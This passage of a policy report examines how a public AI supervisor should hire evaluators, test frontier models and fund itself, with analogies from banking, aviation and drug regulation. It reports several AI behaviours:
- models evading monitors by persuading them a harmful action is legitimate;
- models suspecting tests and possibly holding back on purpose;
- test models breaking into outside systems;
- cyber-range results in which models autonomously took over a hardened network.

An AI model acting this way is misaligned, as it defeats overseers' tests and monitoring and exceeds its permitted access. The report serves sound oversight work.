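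Promotion seems a safer incentive. *Incentivizing Financial Regulators* (Kalmenovitz, 2021) studied all SEC enforcement attorneys between 2002 and 2017 and found that those with stronger promotion incentives took part in more enforcement, especially against severe misconduct, and in tougher settlements. This is a reason for an AI agency to promote strong evaluators without making them managers. The UK institute does this by hiring researchers at junior, senior, staff and principal levels.

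### Contracts and borrowed staff

The AI Office hires contract staff for one year and can extend their contracts to a total of six years. A fixed term suits researchers who want a few years in government, and it lets the agency change its mix of skills as the technology changes. But the six-year limit forces the agency to lose its most experienced contract staff, and one guaranteed year is a weak offer to someone who has to move to Brussels. A first contract of four or five years would offer more security and keep most of the flexibility.

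Secondment lets an agency use people it could not hire. Under the US Intergovernmental Personnel Act, federal agencies can borrow staff from universities and some non-profit bodies for up to two years, normally extendable to four. The home institution can keep paying the salary and have the agency reimburse it, which avoids the government pay scale. The act does not cover loans from companies. An AI agency should apply the same exclusion to evaluators, since someone on loan from a developer would be judging their employer or its competitors.

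Public pay is also most competitive when agencies recruit from universities, as the Turing Institute's salaries show. An agency can fund doctoral students and share appointments with a department. But it takes years to produce an experienced evaluator this way, and university researchers seldom have access to unreleased models. Partnerships are therefore better for developing methods and finding recruits than for completing reviews by a deadline.

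There is little direct evidence on how any of these arrangements affects supervision, but somewhat better evidence on who stays. Chen and colleagues found that merit pay mainly drove out people who had given up little salary to join the government, while those who had given up more tended to stay. Agencies can look for people willing to make that larger sacrifice and offer them things a company cannot. The UK institute's recruits, for example, get access to several developers' models before release, whereas a developer's employees mostly see only their own company's.

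### Nationality, location and speed

AI Office staff must be EU citizens. Siddhi Pal of the think tank Interface told Transformer that the pool of European AI talent was very small, and that experts in demand tended to choose the United States or cities such as London and Paris over Brussels. The UK's AI Security Institute can hire people of almost any nationality for technical roles and sponsor their visas, according to its guidance for applicants.

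Security clearance further reduces the pool of candidates. In Britain the middle levels usually require at least two years' recent residence, and the highest usually requires ten. A 2025 notice for a chemical and biological specialist, reposted on IT Jobs Watch as *Research Scientist*, required the highest level, which largely restricted the job to UK nationals. The institute sets the requirement job by job, which seems right, because requiring the highest clearance for every job would exclude most of the world's evaluators to protect secrets that only a few of them would ever handle.

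Slow hiring can lose candidates whom a good salary would attract. The AI Office's 2026 call for applications closed in September, and the jobs begin during 2027 if the budget allows. Applicants have to register in a general EU database and pass a standard test before they can start. In autumn 2025 Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group on AI risk, told Transformer that candidates had taken other jobs while they waited. The UK institute also puts candidates through as many as six stages, but its founders deliberately kept it free of much of the usual civil-service procedure.

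A larger budget does not solve hiring problems by itself. When Congress raised the SEC's budget by 45% in 2003, the agency planned to add 842 posts, but the GAO told Congress that late funding and hiring difficulties would slow the agency's spending. A new AI agency should get its hiring powers before its enforcement powers, or at least at the same time.

### What happened when the supervisors left

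The best evidence that staffing affects supervision comes from 1983, when the body that supervised savings and loan associations, or thrifts, in Texas and four neighbouring states moved from Little Rock, Arkansas, to Dallas. Kandrac and Schlusche (2018), in *The Effect of Bank Supervision on Risk Taking*, found that 37 of the 48 supervision staff resigned. Only two of those who remained were field supervisors, and they were responsible for almost 500 thrifts between them. Later in the crisis, supervisors normally had no more than three each.

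The rules did not change, so Kandrac and Schlusche could compare the thrifts that lost their supervisors with others that faced the same rules but kept theirs. The thrifts without supervisors increased their risky property investments by about 7 percentage points of total assets. They also grew faster and were more likely to fail, and their failures cost taxpayers more. Similar commercial banks in the region, which had a different supervisor, showed no such pattern, so the local economy is an unlikely explanation. In a 2017 version of the study, Kandrac and Schlusche reported that the extra risk-taking stopped after emergency examiners arrived from elsewhere about two years later.

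This study is worth reading before a government moves its AI agency to a cheaper city, but it has limits as a guide to staffing levels. The thrifts gambled with government-insured deposits, and frontier developers do not face that temptation in the same form. The study also covers a near-total loss of supervision, so it offers little evidence on whether an agency with 20 evaluators should hire five more.

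Evidence on smaller differences points the same way. *The Impact of Supervision on Bank Performance* (Hirtle, Kovner and Plosser, 2020) compares the largest banks in each US district, which get more of their supervisors' time, with similar banks that rank lower in another district. The banks that got more attention held less risky loans, and their growth and profits were no lower. *Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal and colleagues) studies American banks that federal and state supervisors examine in turn on a fixed schedule. Federal supervisors downgraded the same banks about twice as often as state supervisors did. This could reflect better training or greater distance from local politics.

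None of these studies isolates the effect of technical skill, so the case for paying AI evaluators well rests partly on inference. Supervisors' time and incentives matter in banking, and unskilled AI evaluators can accomplish very little with their time.

### Whether AI tools reduce the headcount

AI models can now write test software, run it and sort through the results, so an agency may need fewer people than these figures suggest. The UK institute's red team already builds automated methods for attacking safeguards. In the worked example, if tools halved the six weeks of testing, each review would take 98 person-weeks, and the agency would need 14 people instead of 20. It could not easily go below 14, because a single review needs that many people at once to cover every specialty.

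AI companies can use models that nobody outside has seen and far more computing power than the agency has, and the agency's own tools may well run on a model bought from a company it supervises. How much this matters depends on the claim under review. To show that a safeguard fails, an evaluator needs only one attack that works, and a somewhat weaker model may find it. Weaker tools matter much more when the evaluator has to confirm that a model cannot help with a cyberattack, because they may miss an ability the model has.

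An agency can reduce the handicap by requiring developers to provide their best internal testing tools and by checking important results with a competitor's model. Both measures need staff who can tell when a tool has missed something, and such people are the hardest to hire. Developers will use AI to work faster too. If this doubled major releases to six a year, the agency would need 28 people even with the better tools.

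## Testing models and checking what developers claim

Much of an evaluator's work starts from a developer's claim that a model poses little risk of some harm, either because it lacks a dangerous ability or because safeguards and monitoring will prevent harm. Many such claims are too vague to check. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that AI companies do not yet make structured, standardised claims that an outsider could cleanly verify or falsify, and that nobody has a settled method for measuring whether a powerful system might try to escape human control.

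The agency has to restate a developer's claim so that a test could contradict it. "The model is not a cyber threat" might become "with its safeguards off and $500 of computing per attempt, the model cannot take over the agency's practice network in 20 attempts". The restated claim is narrower than what the public wants to know, but the agency and the developer can at least agree on what would refute it.

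### From the developer's files to a written judgement

| Step | Equipment | Computing power | Secure handling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obtain the developer's evidence | Protected document store, log of questions and answers | Very little | Access for named staff only |
| Get access to the model and internal data | Company laptops or a secure room | Little if the model runs on the developer's servers, a large cluster of AI chips if the agency holds the weights | No logging of the evaluators' work by the developer; protection of any weights against foreign spies |
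| Run independent tests | Practice networks, scoring software, subject specialists | Tens to hundreds of dollars per attempt in recent cyber tests | No internet connection; secrecy for the test questions |
| Look for misleading results | Full transcripts and tools to search them | Enough to repeat the tests under changed conditions | Same as for the tests, since transcripts may contain working attacks |
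| Write the judgement | A public version and a confidential one | Almost none | A legal check for trade secrets and dangerous details |

Obtaining evidence from a developer can take longer than testing its model. According to the Japanese journalist 春夏冬 (2026), in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限*, the biosecurity group SecureBio reviewed the chemical and biological part of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report. SecureBio received the unredacted report and 110 pages of extra material, and Anthropic answered more than 70 follow-up questions over two months. The review covered only one kind of risk at one cooperative company. An agency that allows two weeks for documents will have to request them well before the model is finished.

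A customer account gives evaluators only the version of a model that the public uses. They also need a version without safeguards and the raw reasoning, the text a model writes while working towards an answer, which developers often hide from users. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI provided internal models with their raw reasoning, along with non-public information, for METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a pilot study by an American nonprofit that evaluates frontier models. An agency seldom needs to hold the weights itself. It can run the model on the developer's servers, provided the developer cannot watch the tests. This is cheaper and spares the agency from guarding weights that foreign intelligence services would like to steal.

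Evaluators have to repeat each test many times, because the same model can fail on one attempt and succeed on the next. In April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed The Last Ones, a simulated attack on a company network, in 3 of 10 attempts, according to the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI). If the model's true success rate is 30%, an evaluator has a 70% chance of seeing it fail on a single attempt and a 34% chance of seeing it fail on three in a row. Even after 12 failures in a row, an evaluator could rule out only success rates above 22% at the usual 95% confidence level.

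Agencies also need to isolate their tests from the outside world. OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems during testing, and AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) mentions an incident during the institute's testing in which a system did not behave as intended. An agency whose tests caused a break-in would have trouble fining a company for a similar one.

A model may score too low on a test because it refused the task, ran out of time or received poor instructions. It may score too high because of a mistake in the set-up or because the developer trained it on similar questions. Evaluators look for these problems by reading transcripts and by rerunning the test with one condition changed at a time. They must also confirm that the version they tested is the one the developer releases.

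The agency should state in writing whether the claim is true and, separately, whether the developer's evidence supports it, because a developer that is right for poor reasons may be wrong about its next model. METR (2026) did this in its review of Anthropic's February claim that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from its models automating research. METR agreed with the conclusion but found Anthropic's evidence inadequate. Anthropic had relied partly on a small staff survey and had counted a missing answer as a negative one in its summary. With only the company's evidence, METR would probably have disagreed with the claim, but other evidence, including its own tests of the model, supported it.

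### The UK institute's test of OpenAI's models

AISI's cyber tests of OpenAI's models show what a government body with skilled staff can do, even without legal power to demand access. For the tests, AISI built a "cyber range", a simulated company network that a model has to attack. In earlier ranges, the designers had planted a weak route. According to AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), the new range, Zero Energy, has no planted route, so a model has to find its own way in.

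Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, describes the range as the network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. The security firm SpecterOps helped build it, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre helped review its security. The network has separate corporate, management and research sections, encrypted or signed internal traffic, and automatic protection on its computers. The model started on a machine with network access but no login, and had to recover the scrambled password of the research section's main administrator. AISI gave it no guidance beyond this goal.

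| Model | Result | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Solved in all 12 runs | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | Solved in all 11 completed runs | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Failed every run | – | – |

At the median cost, the 23 successful runs used roughly $7,000 of computing. The network, which took five months to design, build and secure, cost much more. One specialist in the middle of AISI's pay range would earn about $59,000 in that time, and the institute must have needed several. An agency that budgets for computing but not for the people who build tests will soon run out of useful tests. Zero Energy was out of date on its first use. Constantin (2026) reported in *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* that AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, said the institute had expected it to last a lot longer.

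The institute tested GPT-6.2 Astra from 10 to 13 November, and could work this quickly only because the range already existed. OpenAI published the model's safety documentation on 17 November, which left it just a few days to act on the result. That is too little time if a test finds something unexpected.

The result supports OpenAI's own rating of both Astra models as "Critical" for cyber capability. Under OpenAI's definition, one way for a model to reach that level is to devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target, given only a high-level goal. AISI reported that both models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built their own tools, which it had not seen in its ranges before. This is useful independent evidence that the models are dangerous, but OpenAI's claim that its safeguards keep the ability away from criminals matters more to the public. AISI tested the models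 with their cyber safeguards disabled, and it cautions in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) that the results do not reflect performance in public use. A supervisor would also need to test the released product to check OpenAI's claim about its safeguards.

AISI published a long list of other limits. No human or AI defenders watched the network, some Windows security features were off, and the network was smaller than most companies' and had no cloud services. A mistake in the router also let the models reach internal services that they should have had to break into first. The mistake weakens the evidence that the models can get in from outside, but not the evidence that they can take over a hardened network once inside. The next version of the range will test the two starting points, outside and inside the network, separately, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra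 Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). AISI was right to publish the mistake, because an agency that conceals one will struggle to defend any of its results in court if the developer finds it.

The failures of GPT-5.6 Sol are harder to interpret. AISI noted that the model might have succeeded with more time, more computing power or different prompting. A test that two models always pass and a third always fails also shows little about how far apart the models are. Tests with several levels of difficulty measure the gap better. Irregular, a private evaluator, reports in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* that on challenges involving real software and hardware, GPT-6 Astra solved 63% of the easy ones and 39% of the hard ones, while GPT-5.6 Sol solved 14% and 17%. Neither solved any in the top category. The difficulty labels are imperfect, since GPT-6 Astra solved fewer of the medium challenges (30%) than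 of the hard ones, but the test can still measure stronger models.

### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

METR's October 2026 review examined a broader claim from Anthropic's August risk report, that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment was low as of 15 July. This meant that Anthropic's models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe by pursuing aims the company did not intend. No single test can settle that claim, and Anthropic supported it with eight narrower ones. The first was that its models were unlikely to have strong "covert capabilities", the skills needed to do harm without anyone noticing.

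Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) called their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* "relatively lightweight". They relied solely on the internal version of the report and did not have the deeper access that Anthropic announced for METR that month. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or redacted any part of it but did neither, and the reviewers made only minor changes in response to its comments.

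METR's best guess was that the risk was low, but mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and less because of safeguards or alignment training. That reassurance no longer holds once a more capable model arrives. METR could not confirm that Anthropic's methods would reliably have detected a high risk. According to 春夏冬, the main reason was that the benchmark for covert capabilities was a poor measure of a model's ability to evade Anthropic's monitoring of its own models. The benchmark missed tactics that later appeared in real incidents, such as persuading a monitor that a harmful action was legitimate. Anthropic had argued that some of these kinds of incident were unlikely.

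METR's review was not redacted, but Anthropic had removed material from the public version of its own risk report, including examples of worrying behaviour by its models and of how its monitors had responded. These examples led METR to think that the monitoring was weaker, and sabotage of safety research a greater risk, than the public version suggested. METR recommended that Anthropic publish four of the withheld items, test its whole monitoring system by attacking it, and consider how AI could corrupt the company's internal safety decisions.

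In November METR published two further studies based on much deeper access. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the reviewers again agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) omits most of the evidence METR had found most informative, because Anthropic redacted it, saying it could help other AI developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions, disclose the redactions, and list the evidence it could and could not discuss.

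More access therefore gave METR better grounds for its conclusions but left outsiders less able to check them. A public supervisor faces the same problem because it must also protect trade secrets. However, a court can read the supervisor's confidential file and overrule it, while METR's readers can rely only on its reputation.

### When a model suspects a test

Evaluators usually assume that a model behaves much the same in a test as in use, but that assumption is getting weaker. When AISI tested a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2, it found that in 96% of cases the model considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether it behaves as intended. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) had already given this awareness of being tested as one reason why Anthropic's conclusions might be overconfident. Anthropic's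 *Risk Report* (2026) listed as a limitation that the awareness might be more common than the company believed.

A model that considers whether it is being tested does not necessarily behave differently, but an agency can seldom tell whether it did, and the effect on the agency's conclusions could be large. Suppose evaluators think there is a 10% chance that a model would misbehave in real use. They build a scenario that would expose such a model 80% of the time and would never flag a well-behaved one. If the model passes, their estimate falls to about 2%. But suppose, as the worst case, that a model that would misbehave suspects a test 96% of the time and always behaves well when it does. The scenario then exposes it only about 3% of the time, and a pass lowers the estimate only from 10% to 9.7%.

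Tests of ability are less affected when a model suspects it is being tested, at least if the model succeeds. GPT-6.2 Astra could not have faked taking over a network, so that result is valid either way. Failures are less reliable evidence because a model could hold back on purpose, and a claim that a model *cannot* do something rests entirely on failures. Bad behaviour in a test can also be misleading if the model treated an obviously artificial scenario as a game.

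Reading a model's reasoning helps an agency find the cases in which the model suspected a test. The agency could then examine only the other cases, but if the model suspected a test 96% of the time, about four in every hundred would remain, probably those that offered the least opportunity for serious harm. A model may also suspect a test without writing it down. AISI reports that several properties that let humans monitor AI systems are weakening, so this method is likely to become less useful.

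A better response is to rely less on invented scenarios. Evaluators can build tests from recordings of real work inside the company and examine what models did when nobody was testing them. Incident records and monitoring logs are the strongest evidence of this kind, and such examples changed METR's opinion in the October review. Only the developer has these records and logs, which is the main argument for putting examiners inside the company.

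### Agency staff, embedded examiners or delegated checks

| Arrangement | What the assessors see | Who can end it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agency staff | Whatever the law lets them demand | The legislature | Too few people, who often see a model late |
| Embedded examiners | Training, monitoring and incidents as they happen | At AI companies today, largely the company; at a bank, the regulator | Dependence on the host's cooperation |
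| Delegated assessment | Nearly everything, if the assessors are the developer's employees | The agency | Pressure from whoever pays the assessors |

Agency staff have the clearest loyalty, and they can compare developers. AISI's cyber tests show that they can answer questions about a finished model very well from outside the company. They are worse placed to find out what happened during training, or whether a company's monitors have caught a model misbehaving.

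In October 2026 Anthropic let six METR staff work inside the company as embedded examiners, with company hardware, office space and roughly the access its own risk team has. Anthropic said in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it aimed to close the gap between what it and its evaluators understand. The team cannot see customer data, legally privileged material or, normally, the models' architecture. 春夏冬 reports that METR must keep the six apart from colleagues on other projects so that they do not pass on secrets. Anthropic cannot veto what they publish, but it can require them to remove information in agreed categories, and it decides what falls into those categories. METR may state publicly what level of access it actually had.

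OpenAI followed in mid-November with agreements for four embedded assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for publication to be delayed. Using several assessors makes it harder for one team that is friendly to OpenAI to dominate the findings, but it may leave some areas outside every assessor's scope.

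Anthropic compares its examiners to the ones that bank regulators keep inside the largest banks. The comparison is fair on access but not on authority. A resident bank examiner works for a public agency, has a legal right to the bank's records and doesn't need the bank's consent to stay. If the examiner finds a serious fault, the agency can order the bank to fix it, whereas METR can only publish what it finds. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, objects that METR has too few staff, has close social ties to people at AI companies, and holds no authority that Anthropic could not revoke. The objection about authority seems decisive for a supervisor, but it is a reason for governments to establish a similar arrangement by law, and hardly a reason for METR to refuse the access.

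Unlike METR's staff, bank examiners keep most of their findings secret. This makes banks franker with them, but it also makes it hard for outsiders to notice when examiners fail. Examiners can miss problems even when they work inside a bank. In 2012, JPMorgan Chase lost about $6 billion on derivatives trades in London, although its main federal regulator had about 65 examiners at the bank. A Senate investigation found that the bank had left the trading unit's results out of regular reports for several months and that the examiners had not pressed for them. An examiner embedded at an AI company needs direct access to the logs, so that oversight doesn't depend on the company sending reports.

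Government examiners could also work in California, where the AI Office has no right to enter developers' offices. A developer could agree to host the Office's staff there, and the Commission might be able to make that commitment binding.

### How delegation failed at Boeing

Under delegated assessment, the company or a body it pays carries out checks for the regulator. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has long certified aircraft this way. From 2009, Boeing had a unit of employees who could approve designs for the FAA. Boeing selected and paid them, and about 45 FAA staff oversaw roughly 1,500 of them.

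The 737 MAX, a new version of an old aircraft, had larger engines that tended to push its nose up in some conditions. Boeing added software called MCAS, which automatically pushed the nose down if an external sensor indicated that it was too high. MCAS relied on one sensor at a time, so a single fault could trigger it repeatedly. FAA engineers at first kept responsibility for approving MCAS, then handed it to Boeing because the software seemed low-risk. In 2016, after flight tests, Boeing made MCAS far more powerful, allowing it to move the horizontal tail by 2.5 degrees each time instead of 0.6. Some of the FAA officials who needed to know did not learn of the change. An international panel of regulators later concluded that information about MCAS had reached the FAA in fragments, through groups that were not in contact with one another.

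Two 737 MAX planes crashed, one off Indonesia in October 2018 and one in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people in total. In both cases a faulty sensor reading had set off the plane's MCAS software. Boeing admitted in a 2021 settlement that two of its pilots had deceived the FAA about MCAS, and that as a result pilots' manuals did not mention it. In a 2016 internal survey, 39% of the Boeing delegates who responded reported undue pressure.

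Delegation was only part of the problem. After the first crash, FAA staff estimated that without a fix the aircraft might have about 15 more fatal accidents over the life of the fleet, and the agency warned pilots but let the planes keep flying. Still, the decision to delegate MCAS is the one an AI agency is most likely to repeat. The FAA judged the software low-risk from an early description and had no reliable way to learn that the description was out of date. AI models change at least as much between an early assessment and release, because developers keep training them.

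### The case for delegating all the same

The FAA's acting head, Daniel Elwell, told the Senate in March 2019 that doing all the certification work itself would take the agency about 10,000 more employees and $1.8 billion. The delegated system also had a strong safety record before the MAX, with no passenger deaths in accidents on scheduled US airlines between February 2009 and April 2018. Company engineers know a design better than inspectors do and can check it while it is still easy to change.

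An AI agency with a few dozen staff has even stronger practical reasons to delegate, since it would otherwise have to delay releases or leave them unchecked. But the FAA could delegate because it had detailed standards, built up over decades, that a Boeing engineer could check a part against. No such standards exist for most AI risks, so a delegate would have to invent the test and, in effect, decide how much risk is acceptable.

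This suggests delegating by type of test. Outside bodies can handle tests with a settled method, such as rerunning a known set of cyber challenges on each new version of a model. The agency should keep anything new for its own staff, especially abilities that no earlier model had, and claims that the developer's monitoring would catch a model misbehaving. Congress made a similar change for aircraft after the crashes, with a 2020 law that requires the FAA to approve the individuals who act on its behalf and to review key assumptions about safety-critical systems before delegating work on those systems. Developers should also have to report any change to a model that could invalidate a delegated result, and the agency should be able to take the work back.

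Anthropic pays the consulting firm Accenture directly to evaluate its models, although Anthropic argues that the money should eventually come from a pooled fund or from government. Until such funding exists, an agency can at least choose the assessor and set the questions.

It can also rerun some of the delegated tests itself, without telling the assessor which ones. If an assessor reports 40 results and four are wrong, an agency that reruns ten at random has a 70% chance of catching at least one. This takes a quarter of the work of rerunning all 40, and the assessor has to expect that any result may be checked. Sampling cannot reveal a risk that the assessor never thought to test for.

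## Choosing where the money comes from

An AI agency can pay for specialist staff, test networks and court cases from four sources. The legislature can give it a share of the state budget. The agency can collect a levy, a compulsory charge on the companies it supervises. It can charge fees for particular services, such as reviewing a model before release. It can also keep the fines it imposes. Each source gives somebody a way to put pressure on the agency. Many agencies combine two or more sources.

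| Source | Who can put pressure on the agency | What the agency is tempted to do |
|---|---|---|
| State budget | Ministers and legislators, usually every year | Avoid decisions that would anger them |
| Levy | The largest payers, if they can leave or bargain | Go easy on the companies that pay most |
| Fees for services | Applicants | Hurry, or take its time if it charges by the hour |
| Fines | Nobody directly, but income dries up when companies behave | Chase the cases that pay best |

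Fines are the easiest source to rule out. *Red Ink in the Rearview Mirror* (Garrett and Wagner, 2009) found that police in North Carolina's counties wrote significantly more traffic tickets in the year after local revenue fell, but did not write fewer after it rose. A frontier AI supervisor funded by fines would have the same motive and a far less steady income. At the EU's ceiling of 3% of turnover, a developer with €20 billion in revenue could owe €600 million in one year, enough to run a 150-person agency for about twelve years. There might then be no fines for the next five years. Any company the agency fined would tell the court that it did so for the money. Britain's financial regulator once used its fines to lower other firms' fees. Since 2012 it has kept only enough to cover its enforcement costs, and the Treasury takes the rest.

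The state budget is the usual starting point, and there is a good case for it, since the public benefits from supervision and elected politicians should have to defend its cost. But a politician who dislikes an agency's decision can offer it less money the next year without giving a reason. Annual budgets also make it hard to promise an evaluator a five-year post.

### What drug companies got for their fees

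Around 1990, American drug companies often waited two years or more for the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to decide on a new medicine, because the agency had too few reviewers. Under the Prescription Drug User Fee Act of 1992, companies pay a fee with each application, now more than $4 million for most new drugs. In return, the FDA commits to review deadlines. It initially aimed to finish 90% of standard reviews within 12 months, later shortened to ten, and 90% of priority reviews within six. A company pays whether or not the FDA approves the drug, so the fee does not directly reward approval.

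The money sped up drug approvals. The GAO found that the median approval time for standard drugs fell from about 27 months in 1993 to 14 months in 2001.

Approvals bunched up in the weeks before the FDA's review deadlines, so Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn (2008), in *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems*, compared drugs approved in the last two months before a deadline with drugs approved at other times. The drugs approved just before a deadline had 5.5 times the odds of later being withdrawn for safety reasons and 4.4 times the odds of later getting a black-box warning, the FDA's most serious label warning. Withdrawals are rare, so the first figure is very uncertain (95% confidence interval 1.3 to 27.8).

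FDA staff disputed some of the data. But Carpenter found the same pattern in a fuller 2012 study with other colleagues, and evidence from the FDA's advisory committees suggested that the deadlines may have reduced the time for the final stage of deliberation.

Slow reviews also lead to deaths. *Cost-Benefit Analysis of the FDA* (Philipson et al., 2008) estimated that quicker access to drugs under the fee system saved the equivalent of 140,000 to 310,000 years of life, while drugs that companies later withdrew caused the loss of at most 56,000. On those figures, the fee system was worth having, even with its rushed approvals.

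For an AI agency, the main lesson of the FDA's fees is that they gave the drug industry a say in review deadlines. Fees now pay for about two-thirds of the FDA's work on human drugs, and Congress has to renew the law authorizing them every five years. Before each renewal, the FDA negotiates its performance goals with the companies. When renewal ran late in 2017, the head of the FDA warned that thousands of staff might get layoff notices. An agency in that position cannot easily tell the industry that it needs more time. If a legislature wants developers to pay for reviews, it should set the timetable separately from the fees and let the agency stop the clock while a developer's evidence is incomplete.

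### Banks that could choose their regulator

American banks pay their supervisors fees based on the bank's size, and they have some choice of supervisor. Banks with a national charter pay the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which gets more than 95% of its income from these fees. If a bank changes its charter, the OCC loses that bank's fees to another supervisor.

Roni Kisin and Asaf Manela, in *Funding and Incentives of Regulators*, tested whether this income affects supervision. Banks that pay higher fees are also larger, so the study uses kinks in the fee schedules to separate the effect of fees from that of size. Above certain sizes, such as $1 billion in assets, each extra dollar of assets brings the regulator a smaller fee. Banks on either side of a kink are much alike, so a sudden change in how supervisors treat them probably comes from the fees. Kisin and Manela found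 that higher fees led to more lenient supervision and riskier banks. They argue that a regulator short of money is reluctant to drive away or shrink a bank that pays well. The fee differences at the kinks are small, so the study is weak evidence on how a regulator would treat a company that supplied a fifth of its budget.

The Office of Thrift Supervision came closer to that situation. In 2007 Countrywide, then the country's largest mortgage lender, gave up its national bank charter and moved from the OCC to the thrift office, taking its fees with it. The office's biggest payer was Washington Mutual, at 12% to 15% of its revenue. A Senate investigation later found that the office's examiners had recorded more than 500 serious deficiencies at Washington Mutual between 2004 and 2008, but that the office did little to make the bank fix them. The bank's collapse in September 2008 was the largest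 bank failure in American history, and in 2010 Congress voted to abolish the office. The fees may not have caused the leniency, since the office's leaders also believed in light supervision.

If five frontier developers shared a levy equally, each would pay 20%, a larger share than Washington Mutual paid. But if one body supervises all frontier models, a developer cannot switch to a friendlier supervisor as Countrywide did. It could still threaten to leave the market, though the law can weaken that threat by making the other developers cover the missing share.

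### Nuclear fees by the hour

Since 1990 Congress has required the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to recover most of its budget from the companies it regulates. Companies pay roughly $5 million a year for each operating reactor, plus around $300 for each hour that commission staff spend on matters specific to them, such as a licence application.

The commission has little financial reason to finish hourly work quickly. Hourly charges fall hardest on applicants with unfamiliar designs, who pay for the staff to learn about them. Congress accepted this complaint in 2024 and ordered a lower hourly rate for companies that want to build advanced reactors. An AI agency that charged by the hour would send its largest bills to developers whose models raised new questions, giving them a reason to volunteer as little information as possible. An annual charge avoids this because the developer pays nothing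 extra when the agency asks another question.

Industry money did not free the commission from Congress either, because Congress still votes on how much it may spend. In 1998 Senator Pete Domenici, who chaired the subcommittee responsible for the commission's budget, threatened to cut that budget by about a third because he thought the commission's inspections were excessive. He later described the episode with some pride in a book. In 2000 the commission introduced a less prescriptive inspection system. It had been moving towards risk-based regulation since 1995, so the threat was probably not the only cause. Still, a legislature that wants a levy to protect an AI agency has to let the agency spend the proceeds without an annual vote.

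### Money outside the yearly budget

In 2024 the US Supreme Court ruled on whether Congress may give up its annual vote on an agency's funding. After the financial crisis, Congress had created the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau and let it draw its money from the Federal Reserve, the central bank. The bureau's director decided how much was reasonably necessary, up to 12% of the Fed's 2009 operating expenses, adjusted for inflation. Trade groups for payday lenders argued that this violated the constitutional rule that public money leaves the Treasury only through appropriations made by law.

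An appeals court agreed in 2022, but the Supreme Court reversed the decision by seven votes to two in *CFPB v. Community Financial Services Association of America*. Justice Clarence Thomas wrote that an appropriation is a law that authorises spending from a specified source of public money for designated purposes. It does not have to be annual or fix an exact sum. Justice Samuel Alito feared in his dissent that Congress could now let agencies escape its control over spending.

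A year later, in *FCC v. Consumers' Research*, the court voted six to three to uphold a charge on telecoms companies that the regulator recalculates every quarter. After these two rulings, a standing levy for a federal AI supervisor looks constitutional if Congress itself states what the money is for and limits the amount.

Such funding later did little to protect the bureau from its own leadership. In February 2025 the acting director, Russell Vought, told the Fed that the bureau needed no new money for the next quarter. That July, Congress cut the ceiling from 12% to 6.5%. A law that frees an agency from yearly budget negotiations also has to stop a hostile head from refusing the money, for example by making the transfer automatic.

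### The EU's fee on the largest platforms

The closest model for a levy on frontier developers is the annual supervisory fee in the EU's Digital Services Act, which regulates online platforms and search engines. The Act's strictest duties apply to services that at least 10% of the EU population use each month. These services must pay the fee to the European Commission, undergo independent audits and give researchers access to data (Peers 2026, *Digital Services Act*).

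*Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2023/1127* (2023) sets out the calculation. The European Commission estimates what supervision will cost next year, including staff, offices and software, and divides the sum among the services, mainly in proportion to their users in the EU. No provider pays more than 0.05% of its group's worldwide profit for the previous financial year. A group with a profit of €10 billion therefore pays at most €5 million, and a group that makes a loss pays nothing. The remaining providers cover any shortfall this leaves.

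This gives the Commission a secure total but annoys the companies that pay it. In the first round in 2023, Meta owed about €11 million and TikTok €3.9 million, while X, Amazon and Snapchat owed almost nothing, according to Techzine's *X and Amazon pay approximately no supervisory fee for European DSA*. Meta complained that loss-making companies paid nothing even if they had more users or made more work for the regulator. The complaint is fair because the cost of supervising a company has little to do with its profit.

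Meta and TikTok sued, and in September 2025 the General Court (2025), the EU's lower court, annulled the decisions that set their 2023 fees, but on a narrow ground. To count users consistently, the Commission had bought estimates from two outside firms and applied a common method to every platform. The judges accepted this approach but objected that the Commission had set out the method in an annex to each company's fee decision. It should have used a delegated act, a type of EU law that the European Parliament and the member states can block.

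The judges did not question the duty to pay, and they kept the annulled decisions in force while the Commission corrected its mistake. They reasoned that an immediate refund could deprive the Commission of the means to supervise anyone. The Commission told Euronews (2025) that the ruling had found no problem with the principle of the fee or the amount.

The Commission has at most 12 months from the day the judgment becomes final to correct the mistake. The judgment is not yet final because the Commission appealed. It filed the appeal in Meta's case on 20 November 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission filed appeal against General Court judgment concerning Digital Services Act*. By the end of March 2026, eleven cases about the fees were pending, including challenges from Google, Amazon and Zalando. Companies were contesting both the user counts and the use of group-wide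 profit, according to MLex's *Big tech's action to contest DSA supervisory fee published* (2026).

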